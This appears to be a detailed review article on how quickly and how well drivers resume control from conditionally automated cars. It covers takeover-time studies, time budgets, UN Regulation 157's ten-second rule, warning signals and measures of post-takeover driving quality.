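Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured how long drivers take to resume control when nothing forces them to hurry. Twenty-six people drove at 70 mph (113 km/h) on a simulated motorway with moderate traffic, once while watching the system and once while reading *National Geographic*. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice asked them to take over or to switch the automation back on. They were to do so only when they felt it was safe. Eriksson's thesis describes the experiment in more detail.

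| | Watching the system | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Median takeover time | 4.57 s | 6.06 s |
| Shortest | 1.98 s | 3.18 s |
| Longest | 25.75 s | 20.99 s |

The median takeover time reported across the 25 papers in Eriksson's review was 2.47 seconds. Drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, who had no deadline, took about two seconds longer, even when they had been watching the system and had nothing to put down. This is good evidence that many drivers in the other experiments were hurrying, although the experiments also differed in other ways. For instance, Eriksson and Stanton's drivers could take over by pressing a button on a tablet in the centre console, and reaching for it may have taken longer than touching the brake.

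The experiment doesn't show that drivers need six seconds. They had about 12 takeovers in each drive, so they were well practised, and most could probably have responded sooner. The takeovers may also have been somewhat hurried. Drivers who had been reading rated the time pressure almost three times as high as those who had been watching, perhaps because they didn't know how long the car could keep driving without them.

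The longest times are more informative than the medians. One driver with no other task to finish took more than 25 seconds to respond to a clear spoken request. That driver may have been waiting for a gap in the traffic, but a system with a ten-second limit would have had to treat the delay as a failure to respond. Eriksson argues that designers should plan for the whole range of drivers, because a system built around the typical driver excludes many others.

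Later work has not narrowed the range to a single figure. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint, still treats the variability of takeover times as a central problem in deciding how early to warn the driver. Mostafavi and colleagues propose that the car store past takeovers and use the one most similar to the current situation to decide how much time to allow. Their 2026 paper presents the design but no test results. It also cites Eriksson and Stanton for takeover times of over 40 seconds, but the longest in that experiment was 25.75 seconds.

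Other researchers have trained computer models to predict takeover time from measurements of drivers' bodies, their tasks and the car's movements. Mostafavi and colleagues report that one such model, DeepTake, achieved 93% accuracy in 2021. They also cite evidence that such models do worse with drivers and situations unlike those in their training data.

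## How much warning drivers need and in what form

A driver who first brakes or steers 2.72 seconds after the takeover request, the average across the experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined, still has to stop the car or steer it past the obstacle. The warning therefore has to be longer than the takeover time. Liang and colleagues, whose 2026 review covers 100 articles, write this as a sum:

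time budget = takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre. A car that brakes from speed v at a constant deceleration a needs v²/2a metres to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in v/2a seconds, so this is the minimum buffer for stopping. At 108 km/h, this is 5 seconds for gentle braking and 1.9 seconds for an emergency stop.

Suppose a stalled car is 10 seconds away. A driver who takes over after 2.72 seconds has 7.3 seconds left and can brake gently. One who needs 6 seconds has to brake at 3.75 metres per second squared, which is firm but manageable. One who needs 9 seconds will hit the car unless there is room to steer around it.

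The minimum buffer grows with speed, so no single time budget suits every road. Gentle braking takes up 3.7 seconds of the budget at 80 km/h and 6 seconds at 130 km/h. This fits Tanshi and Söffker's finding, cited by Liang and colleagues, that a 7-second budget was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

### What researchers recommend

Liang and colleagues list eleven example studies whose researchers recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In the ten studies that also reported takeover times, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6.00 seconds. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

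The average buffer is a weak basis for a design rule. In eight of the eleven studies, the researchers recommended a time budget at least as long as the longest they had tested. A team that compares only 4 and 7 seconds cannot tell whether 9 would be better. Wu and colleagues (2024) also raised the average by recommending 15 seconds at 60 km/h, which left a buffer of nearly 12 seconds. Without their study, the average buffer is 5.3 seconds.

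Liang and colleagues describe the relationship between time budget and takeover quality as an inverted U. Takeovers go badly when the budget is too short, improve as it grows beyond the takeover time, and slowly get worse again when it is needlessly long. They drew this curve without numbers, as a starting point for later experiments.

There is fairly good evidence that short warnings are dangerous. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) describe two examples in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* In a simulator experiment by Mok and colleagues, only a few drivers got past a hazard safely with 2 seconds' warning, and drivers did considerably better with 5 or 8. Samuel and colleagues compared warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds and found that drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as they did when already driving.

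The evidence against long time budgets is weaker, and much of it concerns comfort and efficiency. Wan and Wu tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable, because safety did not improve much beyond that. Huang and Pitts warn that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it, which would be a safety problem. But in a study by Yin and Pan, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. The point at which a longer budget becomes worse therefore depends on the driver and on how much weight researchers give to comfort.

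### Drivers spend some of the extra time

Drivers generally take longer to take over when they have a longer budget, as Zhang and colleagues found, because they have less reason to hurry. The averages from Wu and colleagues' experiment, which Liang and colleagues reproduce, show how much of the extra time remains:

| Time budget | Takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
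| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

Lengthening the warning from 3 to 11 seconds gave drivers eight more seconds. They took over 1.4 seconds later and had 6.6 more seconds for the manoeuvre. Judged by takeover time alone, the 3-second warning would look best, but it left drivers less than a second to act.

### Planning for slow drivers

Average takeover times reveal little about the drivers who are most likely to run out of time. In an experiment by Li and colleagues (2018), older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Liang and colleagues list these figures but not how many drivers took longer than a given time.

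We can estimate this by assuming that the takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This is a reasonable choice because it allows for a few very long times and no negative ones. The spread σ and centre μ of the bell curve follow from the average and standard deviation:

σ² = ln(1 + (1.84 / 4.33)²) = 0.166, so σ = 0.407

μ = ln(4.33) − 0.166 / 2 = 1.383

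The natural logarithm of a 7-second budget is 1.946, which is (1.946 − 1.383) / 0.407 = 1.38 standard deviations above the centre. About 8% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. For a 10-second budget, the share is about 1%.

These drivers would not have touched the controls before the budget ran out. Others would have taken over with too little time to manoeuvre. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested buffers of 3 to 6 seconds and found that drivers needed at least 4 to keep collisions below the limit the researchers had set. The last column of this table uses that figure:

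| Time budget | Drivers who have not taken over | Drivers with less than 4 s left |
|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 8% | 76% |
| 10 s | 1% | 16% |
| 12 s | 0.3% | 4% |
| 15 s | Under 0.1% | 0.6% |

On these assumptions, 7 seconds is clearly too short for this group, and about one driver in six would need more than 10 seconds.

The estimates are probably too pessimistic for emergencies. Li and colleagues' scenario was not urgent, so the drivers could have responded sooner. When Körber and colleagues (2016) tested urgent takeovers, older drivers who were talking on the phone in dense traffic took 3.56 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.10. By the same method, fewer than 1% of them would need more than 7 seconds. They could watch the road during the call, though, and drivers who are reading might respond more slowly.

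The estimated share of very slow takeovers also depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. If Li and colleagues' takeover times followed a normal distribution, only 0.1% would exceed 10 seconds, about a tenth of the log-normal estimate. An experiment with a few dozen drivers can't settle which distribution is right, because it would probably include nobody that slow.

### How long it takes to understand the traffic

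A driver can start braking before knowing what is in the next lane. To find out how long drivers need to learn this, Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people 1- to 20-second animated clips of a three-lane motorway. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a map and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own.

Participants placed the cars more accurately as the clips grew longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgements of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. Lu and colleagues conclude that people grasp the layout of traffic quickly but need 20 seconds or more to assess relative speeds.

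A driver approaching a stalled car mainly needs to know about the lane beside the car. Ten seconds would be too short if the driver also had to memorise the positions of four or six vehicles. The speeds in the clips were also hard to tell apart, since no car was more than 9 km/h faster or slower than the participant's own. A van closing at 40 km/h would be easier to notice. However, real drivers may need more time than the participants, who were in their twenties or early thirties and only had to watch. A real driver also has to put down a phone and find the pedals.

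The experiment gives a good reason to prefer braking to an immediate lane change when time is short. Braking mainly requires knowing what is ahead and behind in the same lane, whereas changing lanes requires judging speeds, which people do slowly.

### The ten-second rule

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive at up to 130 km/h on motorway-type roads. Britain approves these systems under the regulation, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

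If the driver does not respond to a takeover request (the UN term is "transition demand"), the system must start a minimal-risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request began. The system keeps driving during the request and, within the first four seconds, must make the warning more insistent and add a haptic signal (one the driver can feel). During the manoeuvre, it turns on the hazard lights and slows the car to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². A car that can't change lanes by itself stops in its current lane. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing down.

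A severe failure is an exception. The system may then start the manoeuvre immediately, so ten seconds is not a guarantee.

These ten seconds also differ from the time budgets in most experiments, which end in a collision or with the automation switching off. Under Regulation 157, the car should come to a stop if the driver does nothing. How early the driver gets the request depends on whether the system knew about the event in advance.

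For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the request has to come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. At 108 km/h, the car covers 300 metres in ten seconds, then needs another 113 metres to stop at 4 metres per second squared. The system would have to issue the request at least 413 metres before the exit, unless the car slowed down earlier. At a constant speed, the driver would have nearly 14 seconds before reaching the exit.

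For an unplanned event, such as the stalled car, the system must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. The regulation sets a minimum distance at which a system must be able to detect objects ahead, which is 106 metres for a top speed of 108 km/h. At that speed the car covers 106 metres in 3.5 seconds, so a system that only just met the minimum would give the driver much less than the ten seconds in the example.

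The United Nations rules deal with this by requiring the system to brake for the obstacle. The car can stop in 90 metres on a good road surface if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so the driver would take over a car that was slowing down or already stopped. This is much safer than relying on someone to look up and brake within 3.5 seconds, though a car stopped in a motorway lane is still at risk from the traffic behind.

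If Li and colleagues' older readers behaved the same way in such a car, they would leave about 1 takeover request in 80 unanswered for ten seconds, and the car would begin to stop. That rate may be tolerable if requests are rare, but daily requests would cause many unnecessary stops.

These figures come from the version of Regulation 157 that took effect in January 2023. According to the Council of the EU, the regulation was due for amendment at a UN meeting in June 2026, so some details may have changed.

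UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the same meeting approved a broader regulation on automated driving systems, which is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth object. Its drafters rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring of cars in use, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers that have to justify their own time budgets will need better evidence about slow drivers than the averages that most studies report.

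### Sound, vibration and light

A driver looking at a phone may miss an icon on the dashboard, but sound and vibration reach drivers wherever they are looking. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster with a sound or vibration alert than with a visual signal alone or no request.

Yoon and colleagues (2019) compared seven kinds of signal. These are their average takeover times, as Liang and colleagues report them:

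| Signal | During a phone conversation | While watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual only | 2.56 s | 2.42 s |
| Vibration only | 2.49 s | 2.18 s |
| Sound only | 2.32 s | 2.23 s |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 s | 1.88 s |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 s | 1.97 s |
| Vibration and sound | 2.18 s | 2.05 s |
| All three | 2.22 s | 1.95 s |

Drivers responded faster to any pair of signals than to any single one, but adding a third brought no clear benefit. They responded about 0.45 seconds sooner to visual and sound signals together than to a visual signal alone, a difference of 13 metres at 108 km/h. That is useful but smaller than the differences between drivers, since the standard deviations were mostly around one second. The stronger argument for using two signals is that a driver who misses one may notice the other. Regulation 157 requires a takeover request to combine a visual signal with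 sound, a haptic signal or both. It also requires the car's own screens to stop showing films or games when the request begins, though the car can't stop a driver from reading a book.

Drivers do not always respond faster to a more urgent signal. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Sadeghian Borojeni and colleagues in which drivers responded quickly to urgent signals on straight roads. On bends, they responded more slowly to urgent signals than to non-urgent ones, perhaps because they needed to look at the bend before taking the wheel and a more urgent signal could not speed that up.

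Sound and vibration can also indicate direction, for example through a speaker or a seat that vibrates on one side. This could save the driver some searching, but the meaning has to be obvious. A buzz on the left might mean that the danger is on the left or that the driver should steer left, and a driver who guesses wrong could steer into another car. A directional signal also requires the system to identify which side is safe, and the system may be requesting a takeover because it can't. A cue that points to the hazard therefore seems safer than one that indicates where to steer.

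### Head-up displays and the 2025 experiments

A head-up display shows information on or near the windscreen, in the driver's line of sight. When driving manually, people often react faster with a head-up display than with one lower down. At Level 3 the advantage is less certain, because the driver may not be looking through the windscreen.

Gomaa and colleagues compared two locations for a takeover warning with 29 people in a simulator. The participants searched for shapes or typed city names on a tablet while the car drove itself. The warning appeared 7 seconds before a collision, either straight ahead on the simulator screen or on a second tablet to the right of the steering wheel. Drivers took over by pressing a button on the wheel.

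In another experiment, with 37 people, the researchers varied the time budget instead, giving drivers 4, 8 or 12 seconds. There was no danger ahead. A countdown showed how long the automation would keep driving, and some participants waited until it ran out. This is more evidence that takeover time depends partly on when drivers choose to take over. The drivers may also have been unusually alert, because about a minute before each takeover request the experimenter told them to start a task.

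Based on the two experiments, Gomaa and colleagues recommend longer time budgets and head-up displays for harmless takeovers in complex surroundings, and shorter budgets and a lower display for hazardous takeovers in simple surroundings. Their design does not support recommending shorter budgets for hazards, because every hazardous event had the same 7-second budget and they varied the budget only in harmless events.

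"Complex" also meant different things in the two experiments. In the display experiment it meant country roads, where the car drove faster, and in the time-budget experiment it meant city streets, which had more traffic. A designer could not safely combine the two sets of results into one rule. It remains plausible that the best place for a warning depends on where the driver is looking, and showing the warning in both places might avoid the need to choose.

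### Notices before the request

A car can also warn in two stages. It might display "please monitor" when it detects roadworks ahead, then issue a takeover request only if it can't get through. The first notice gives the driver time to put down the phone and look around, while the second makes clear when to act.

This could ease the conflict between short and long budgets. An unnecessary notice takes the driver a few seconds to read, whereas an unnecessary takeover exposes them to the risks of a handover. But if nine notices in ten lead to nothing, drivers will probably learn to ignore them. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, also note that very early warnings can seem less urgent or be easy to ignore.

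A "please monitor" request also raises a problem of responsibility, because a Level 3 driver does not have to supervise the car. The system must remain safe even if the driver ignores the request. If it relies on the driver to watch the road, it is operating at Level 2 during those seconds.

Wang and colleagues tested the smell of peppermint as an unusual first signal. Their 18 participants watched the road in a simulated automated car for over 20 minutes, until a beep signalled them to take over before they hit a stationary vehicle. Some takeovers had only the beep. In others, the experimenter was told to release the scent at the same moment as the beep or three seconds earlier.

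| | Beep only | Scent released with beep | Scent released 3 s before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average takeover time | 3.78 s | 3.18 s | 2.12 s |
| Collisions | 6 of 12 | 7 of 13 | 3 of 8 |
| Drivers who recalled the scent | 0 of 12 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 8 |

Drivers given the early peppermint scent took over faster, but only two of the eight recalled smelling anything (last row), so it is hard to credit the scent. Their takeover time also comes from only six people. Technical faults eliminated 21 of the 54 planned takeovers, and each arrangement was tested in a different fixed driving scenario, which could explain the differences.

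Wang and colleagues present the results as a source of hypotheses. In a pilot test, people noticed the scent about three seconds after the experimenter sprayed it, so a scent released three seconds before the beep may reach the driver at about the same time as the beep. They conclude that this delay makes scent a poor choice for an urgent warning, although it might still suit a gradual one.

### Adapting the budget to the driver

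No fixed warning time suits every driver, so Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive one. The system would predict how long the driver needs in the current situation, add a preset buffer, and issue the takeover request that far in advance. A driver watching the road might get 8 seconds, while one absorbed in a film might get 14.

The system has to allow for drivers who take longer than average. If it predicted the average of 4.33 seconds for each of Li and colleagues' older drivers who were reading, and added a 4-second buffer, about 42% of them would take longer than predicted and have less than 4 seconds left. To leave 99% of them with the full buffer, it would have to allow 10.3 seconds for the takeover and 14.3 seconds in total. Better information about the driver could narrow the range, but some of the variation is within the same person from one occasion to the next.

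The predicted takeover time also depends on the time budget it is meant to determine. Gold, Happee and Bengler (2018) built a model of takeover time from six simulator experiments, and the time budget was a significant predictor, along with traffic density and practice. The system would therefore have to predict the outcome of several possible budgets and compare them. If it only predicted a takeover time and added a buffer, the driver might use some of the added time before taking over. The model might not apply to other situations, since Zhang and colleagues point out that all six experiments used the same scenario, in which two crashed cars blocked the lane.

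The system could base such predictions on the traffic, the driver's past takeovers and camera data on where the driver is looking. Liang and colleagues write that signals of visual attention, which these cameras provide, are ready for use, but they classify the evidence as still emerging in their comparison table.

The sensors limit how much warning the system can give, however well it predicts the time a driver needs. If it detects the stalled car 106 metres ahead, it can't give a driver who responds slowly a 14-second warning, but it can slow down to gain time or stop without the driver's help. It also can't delay the warning for a driver who responds quickly, because Regulation 157 requires an immediate request for unplanned events. Under the current rules, adaptive budgets are therefore most useful for exits and other limits known in advance. For these, the system should issue the request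 early when the time the driver needs is uncertain, since an early request is usually only a nuisance.

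## How well drivers control the car after taking over

Takeover quality is how safely and steadily drivers control the car after taking over. It is harder to measure than takeover time because it has no single unit. A longer warning gives drivers more time for the manoeuvre, but they may still brake too hard, swerve into another car or wander in their lane.

### Five measures and their weaknesses

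Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, reviewed 71 papers on Level 3 takeovers from 2009 to January 2020. Every paper reported at least one measure of quality. These are five of the main ones:

| Measure | What researchers calculate | Papers using it |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-position variability | Standard deviation of the car's sideways position | 19 |
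| Minimum time to collision | Lowest value of the gap ahead divided by the closing speed | 17 |
| Steering reversals | How often the driver turns the wheel one way and then back by at least a set angle | 8 |
| Peak acceleration | Strongest acceleration or braking (7 papers) or sideways acceleration (5 papers) | See left |
| Crashes | Number of collisions | 7 |

Even lane-position variability appears in only about a quarter of the papers, so their results are hard to compare. Each measure can also mislead when used alone.

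Lane-position variability measures how much the car's sideways position changes, so a driver who stays exactly 80 cm off centre scores zero. Changing lanes raises the score, however smoothly the driver does it. A driver who spends half the time in the middle of one 3.5-metre lane and half in the middle of the next scores about 1.75 metres. The measure therefore suits only stretches where the driver should stay in lane.

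Researchers count steering reversals to measure how often drivers correct their steering, but a correction may be a sign of trouble or of careful driving. *Getting back into the loop* (Mole, Lappi and colleagues, 2019), a review of how people regain control of steering, recommends looking at steering and lane position together. It cites an experiment in which Eriksson and Stanton found little difference in lane position between manual and automated modes, but large differences in how much the steering wheel moved, which lane position alone would not have shown.

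Peak acceleration shows how close the driver came to the limit of the tyres' grip, which braking and steering share. A driver who brakes at 6 metres per second squared while cornering at 5 has a total acceleration of √(6² + 5²), or 7.8 metres per second squared, nearly as much as in an emergency stop. A high peak doesn't always mean poor control, because an emergency stop is sometimes the right response.

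Time to collision is the time left before the driver hits the car ahead if neither car changes speed. A driver 40 metres behind and closing at 10 metres a second has 4 seconds. The lowest value during the takeover shows how near the driver came to crashing. Hard braking can keep this value high, so a takeover can score well on time to collision but poorly on acceleration.

Crashes are the most important outcome, but a typical experiment has too few of them to compare groups. For example, if 1 of 20 drivers crashes in one group and 4 of 20 crash in another, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in three even if the groups were equally safe.

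### What the pooled results say

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2020) combined 51 experiments. Non-driving tasks made takeovers worse, especially tasks that competed with driving for the same mental or physical resources. Extra information during the takeover made no difference. There was only weak evidence that shorter time budgets impair performance.

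The last result is surprising, given how badly drivers did with two seconds' warning in Mok and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that Weaver and DeLucia looked at both the timing and the quality of takeovers. Drivers with little time tend to respond sooner, which looks like an improvement in timing even if they then control the car less well.

The same problem affects *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies. Shorter takeover times were associated with harder acceleration, more variable lane position and moderately more crashes. Urgent situations force drivers both to respond quickly and to manoeuvre hard, so urgency could explain the whole pattern, and the results don't show that drivers should take longer to respond. When Körber and colleagues put two groups in the same emergency, all six crashes were in the group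 that took over later.

### Forty seconds to settle down

Takeover quality also matters outside emergencies. Merat and colleagues studied routine takeovers on a simulated motorway 88 km long, with gentle bends and a speed limit of 70 mph (113 km/h). In one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes of use. In another, it switched off when the driver looked away from the road centre for ten seconds. Each time, the driver steered for a minute before the automation came back on.

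For the first ten seconds, the drivers made few steering corrections and the car's lane position varied little. Merat and colleagues think the drivers had not yet properly resumed steering, so they don't regard this as good control. The automation had left the car in the middle of its lane, so errors may have taken a while to build up. Corrections and lane-position variability then rose sharply and settled after about 35 to 40 seconds, or 1.1 to 1.25 km at 70 mph.

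The drivers made more small steering corrections after the regular switch-offs than after those triggered by looking away. Merat and colleagues interpret the extra corrections as better control, but Cao and colleagues treat a high rate of steering reversals as a sign of distraction. Lane position also looked steadier after the regular switch-offs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

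Merat and colleagues conclude that drivers regain control better when they expect the automation to switch off. But in the drive where the switch-off was unexpected, it was designed to happen after drivers had looked away for ten seconds, so inattention could explain the difference as well as surprise could. The comparison also uses only the first switch-off in each drive, because many drivers soon learned how to keep the automation on. Only one driver was inattentive enough for it to switch off all nine times.

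The number of participants is unclear. The paper reports that 46 people finished and 12 had missing data, which should leave 34, not the 37 it lists. The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests imply that the second-by-second results come from even fewer people: 26 for gaze, 24 for steering corrections and 20 for lane position.

Forty seconds is a rough figure. The experiment had no fully manual drive for comparison, so it doesn't show whether participants were driving as well as they normally do by then. The participants had also taken part in two earlier automation experiments, and newcomers might need longer. But Mole and colleagues cite two later experiments in which lane position became steady again within several seconds.

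### Taking over is not the same as avoiding the car

*Coming Back into the Loop* (Louw, Markkula and colleagues, 2017) distinguished switching off the automation from starting to avoid a crash, which many experiments treat as one event. It used the Leeds fog experiment with 75 drivers. In the two emergencies, the car in front braked at 5 metres per second squared, three seconds after the view cleared and the alert began.

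Drivers could switch off the automation with a button, the brake or a turn of the wheel. To find the start of the avoidance manoeuvre, the researchers looked for a clear braking or steering action and traced it back to its beginning. This excluded light touches that did nothing to prevent a crash. The table gives average times from the moment the view cleared:

| View during automation | Automation off | Avoidance begins | Time between |
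|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3.70 s | 4.95 s | 1.25 s |
| Clear, with memory task | 4.11 s | 4.93 s | 0.82 s |
| Light fog | 4.13 s | 4.68 s | 0.55 s |
| Heavy fog with quiz | 4.39 s | 4.96 s | 0.57 s |
| Heavy fog | 4.53 s | 5.10 s | 0.57 s |

Drivers who had seen the road all along took over significantly sooner than those in heavy fog, by about 0.8 seconds, but the two groups began to avoid the car at about the same time, with no significant difference. A study that measured only takeover time would have concluded that the clear view gave drivers a useful head start.

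A late start to the avoidance manoeuvre predicted a crash, but a long takeover time did not. However, in 13 cases drivers took over before the car in front had braked, and none of them crashed. This may be chance, as the analysis included only 16 crashes, but a very early takeover could also help.

The analysis probably also leaves out some of the worst takeovers. Louw and colleagues excluded 26 of the 150 emergencies, two of which each driver faced. In 11 of the excluded cases, the driver had steered while braking so hard that the car skidded. The analysis of where these drivers looked included 23 crashes, seven more than this one.

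All the drivers who crashed in the remaining cases had only braked. Steering can still prevent a crash when it is too late to brake. Moving a car 2 metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.9 seconds, whereas an emergency stop from 108 km/h has to begin 1.9 seconds before the obstacle. But steering only helps if there is clear space to steer into, and there was none in Zeeb and colleagues' emergency.

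### How late is too late

To compare how urgent the situation was when each driver acted, Louw and colleagues used inverse time to collision:

inverse time to collision = closing speed / gap

Inverse time to collision is measured per second and rises as the danger grows. A value of 0.3 per second corresponds to a time to collision of 3.3 seconds. Drivers can judge it without knowing the distance or the speed, because it roughly equals the rate at which the image of the car ahead grows, divided by the size of the image. Researchers call this growth looming.

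Looming also seems to determine when people brake in ordinary driving. Louw and colleagues cite studies of real crashes and near-crashes in which most drivers reacted within a second of the looming value reaching about 0.2. Safe-D (2021), an American university research programme, used real crash data and a simulator experiment, and also found that looming was important for predicting braking and steering.

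In Louw and colleagues' experiment, every driver who crashed had started to act after the value passed about 0.3 per second. Their paper describes a collision if the driver does nothing for three seconds after the car in front brakes. If that means the cars touch at three seconds, the gap must have been ½ × 5 × 3², or 22.5 metres. After t seconds of braking, with the driver's own car holding its speed:

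inverse time to collision = 5t / (22.5 − 2.5t²)

This reaches 0.3 after about 1.15 seconds, which leaves 1.85 seconds before the crash. The ordinary time-to-collision formula would give 3.3 seconds, because it does not account for the car in front still slowing down.

These numbers don't quite fit the results, though. The average driver began to avoid the car between 1.7 and 2.1 seconds after it braked, yet Louw and colleagues report that most drivers acted before the value reached 0.3. Perhaps three seconds was the last moment a driver could still act, not the moment of impact. If the gap was 47 metres, as it was when Merat and colleagues' simulated car followed others at 70 mph, the value would reach 0.3 after 2.1 seconds and the crash would come 2.2 seconds later. Either way, a driver who waited until 0.3 had about two seconds left.

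A value of 0.3 per second is less alarming when the obstacle is already stationary. A driver approaching the stalled car at 108 km/h starts 300 metres away, where the value is 0.1. It reaches 0.2 with five seconds left, the last chance to stop gently. At 0.3, the driver has 100 metres and 3.3 seconds left and can still stop by braking at 4.5 metres per second squared, so this value does not always mean that a crash is unavoidable.

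Late action was also associated with crashing, as expected, since a late driver has less room. Drivers in all five groups moved the wheel or pedal faster when the situation was more urgent, much as people do in manual driving, so they were apparently still able to match their response to the danger. Harsh braking may therefore be a sensible response to a late start, and a researcher who counts it as poor control could miss the real problem, the delay.

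### Why steering is poor at first

A driver who can brake or swerve hard in an emergency may not be able to steer smoothly right after a takeover. Mole and colleagues describe two skills that automation may disrupt.

The first is calibration, which means knowing how far to turn the wheel to get the desired movement. This changes with the speed, the load and the road surface. At twice the speed, the same turn of the wheel produces roughly four times the sideways acceleration. A driver who switches on the automation at 60 km/h and takes over at 120 km/h must therefore steer much more gently, perhaps on a road that has become wet. In manual driving, people adjust to these changes because they constantly feel and see the results of their own steering, but they don't get this practice during automation.

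Russell and colleagues (2016) tested recalibration in a real car by making the steering more sensitive between takeovers. Drivers turned the wheel too far at first and steered jerkily. Even though the researchers had warned them of the change, they needed about ten attempts at a lane change, each with around 15 seconds of steering, to become as smooth as before, or up to two and a half minutes of steering in total. Making the wheel heavier to turn instead had little effect.

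This is good evidence that a warning can't replace practice. It is weaker evidence of how long an ordinary takeover disrupts steering, because the researchers changed the car itself. Drivers should recalibrate faster when little has changed since they last steered.

The second skill is coordinating gaze and steering. People driving manually usually look where they want to be in one or two seconds and steer towards it, and their steering in turn affects where they look next. When the car steers itself, drivers look further ahead or away from the road, so after a takeover they have to coordinate gaze and steering again.

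In experiments on manual steering, people who had to look to one side tended to drift that way. A driver who keeps staring at a stalled car might therefore steer towards it while trying to get past. Mole and colleagues also suggest that where drivers look during automation might affect their steering just after the takeover, but nobody had tested this when they wrote their review.

Navarro and colleagues' obstacle experiment shows that the two explanations are hard to separate. Drivers who had just taken over from automatic steering looked at the obstacle about as early as manual drivers did, but swerved more sharply. They may have lost their calibration through lack of practice, looked too little at the part of the road that normally guides steering, or both.

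If drivers need to steer to recalibrate, an instant switch from full automation to none is a poor way to hand over control. Mole and colleagues suggest letting the driver and the system steer together for a while, so the driver can feel what the car is doing before taking full control. They also suggest a head-up display that shows drivers where to look. Both ideas are plausible, but designers would first need to know how quickly calibration fades and which gaze patterns help.

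### Predicting the first few seconds

Recent studies try to identify which drivers will control the car badly, and some do so during the takeover. Liang and colleagues analysed 466 takeovers by 57 drivers in their 2025 experiment. They tested whether situation awareness and spare capacity could improve predictions based on the drivers' age, experience and driving style. Spare capacity is how capable drivers feel minus how demanding they find the task. The researchers estimated it from questionnaires and eye movements.

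Situation awareness improved predictions of how soon drivers looked at the road and pressed the button to take over, but added little to predictions of how they then handled the car. Accounting for spare capacity cut the prediction error by 10% for peak steering angle, 14% for peak acceleration and 13% for peak braking. Drivers with less spare capacity made more abrupt movements. Neither factor improved predictions of minimum time to collision.

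This supports the idea that a quick first reaction and smooth control depend on partly different things. But the drivers rated their capability and the difficulty of the task after each takeover. A driver who had just braked violently might have called the task difficult for that reason, so the ratings may reflect poor control as well as help explain it.

*Highly automated driving*, a 2025 study of individual abilities, measured success by crashes. Working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, was the most important predictor of success, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Oddly, people who were better at suppressing impulsive responses were more likely to crash. They may have held back when they needed to act, but this is a guess.

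Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, tried to predict crashes. Their 41 drivers each took over 32 times at 100 km/h, with 4 to 10 seconds' warning before roadworks closed the lane. The figures in the paper imply about 350 crashes in 1,312 takeovers, or 27%.

The model simulates a driver who misjudges distances, dislikes looming objects and acts after a delay. It compares the real driver's last half second of driving with many simulated versions, gives more weight to those that fit best and uses them to predict the next three seconds. It repeats this process, which matters because a driver may be confused at first and alert a moment later.

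Sun and colleagues tested the model on 200 of the crashes, alongside a version without the human limitations and a simple rule that every car keeps its speed and direction:

| Crashes predicted at least this early | Full model | Without human limits | Constant speed and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 89.5% | 41.5% | 22.0% |
| 1 s | 80.5% | 12.0% | 19.5% |
| 2 s | 58.5% | 0% | 15.0% |

One second is too short for a driver to respond to another warning, but the car could brake in that time. Braking at 8 metres per second squared for one second reduces speed by 29 km/h, which would make a crash much less severe and might prevent it.

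However, this test contained only takeovers that ended in a crash. A system that predicted a crash every time would have scored 100%, so the results don't show how often the model would brake when the driver had the car under control. Such false alarms matter because sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. The drivers were also young, with an average age of 23, and by the end they had far more practice at takeovers than most owners will get.

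### What a short takeover time is worth

Takeover time is useful for setting a minimum warning time, since a driver who responds after the time budget has run out can't avoid the hazard. It is a poor way to rank drivers or designs when all the drivers respond within the budget.

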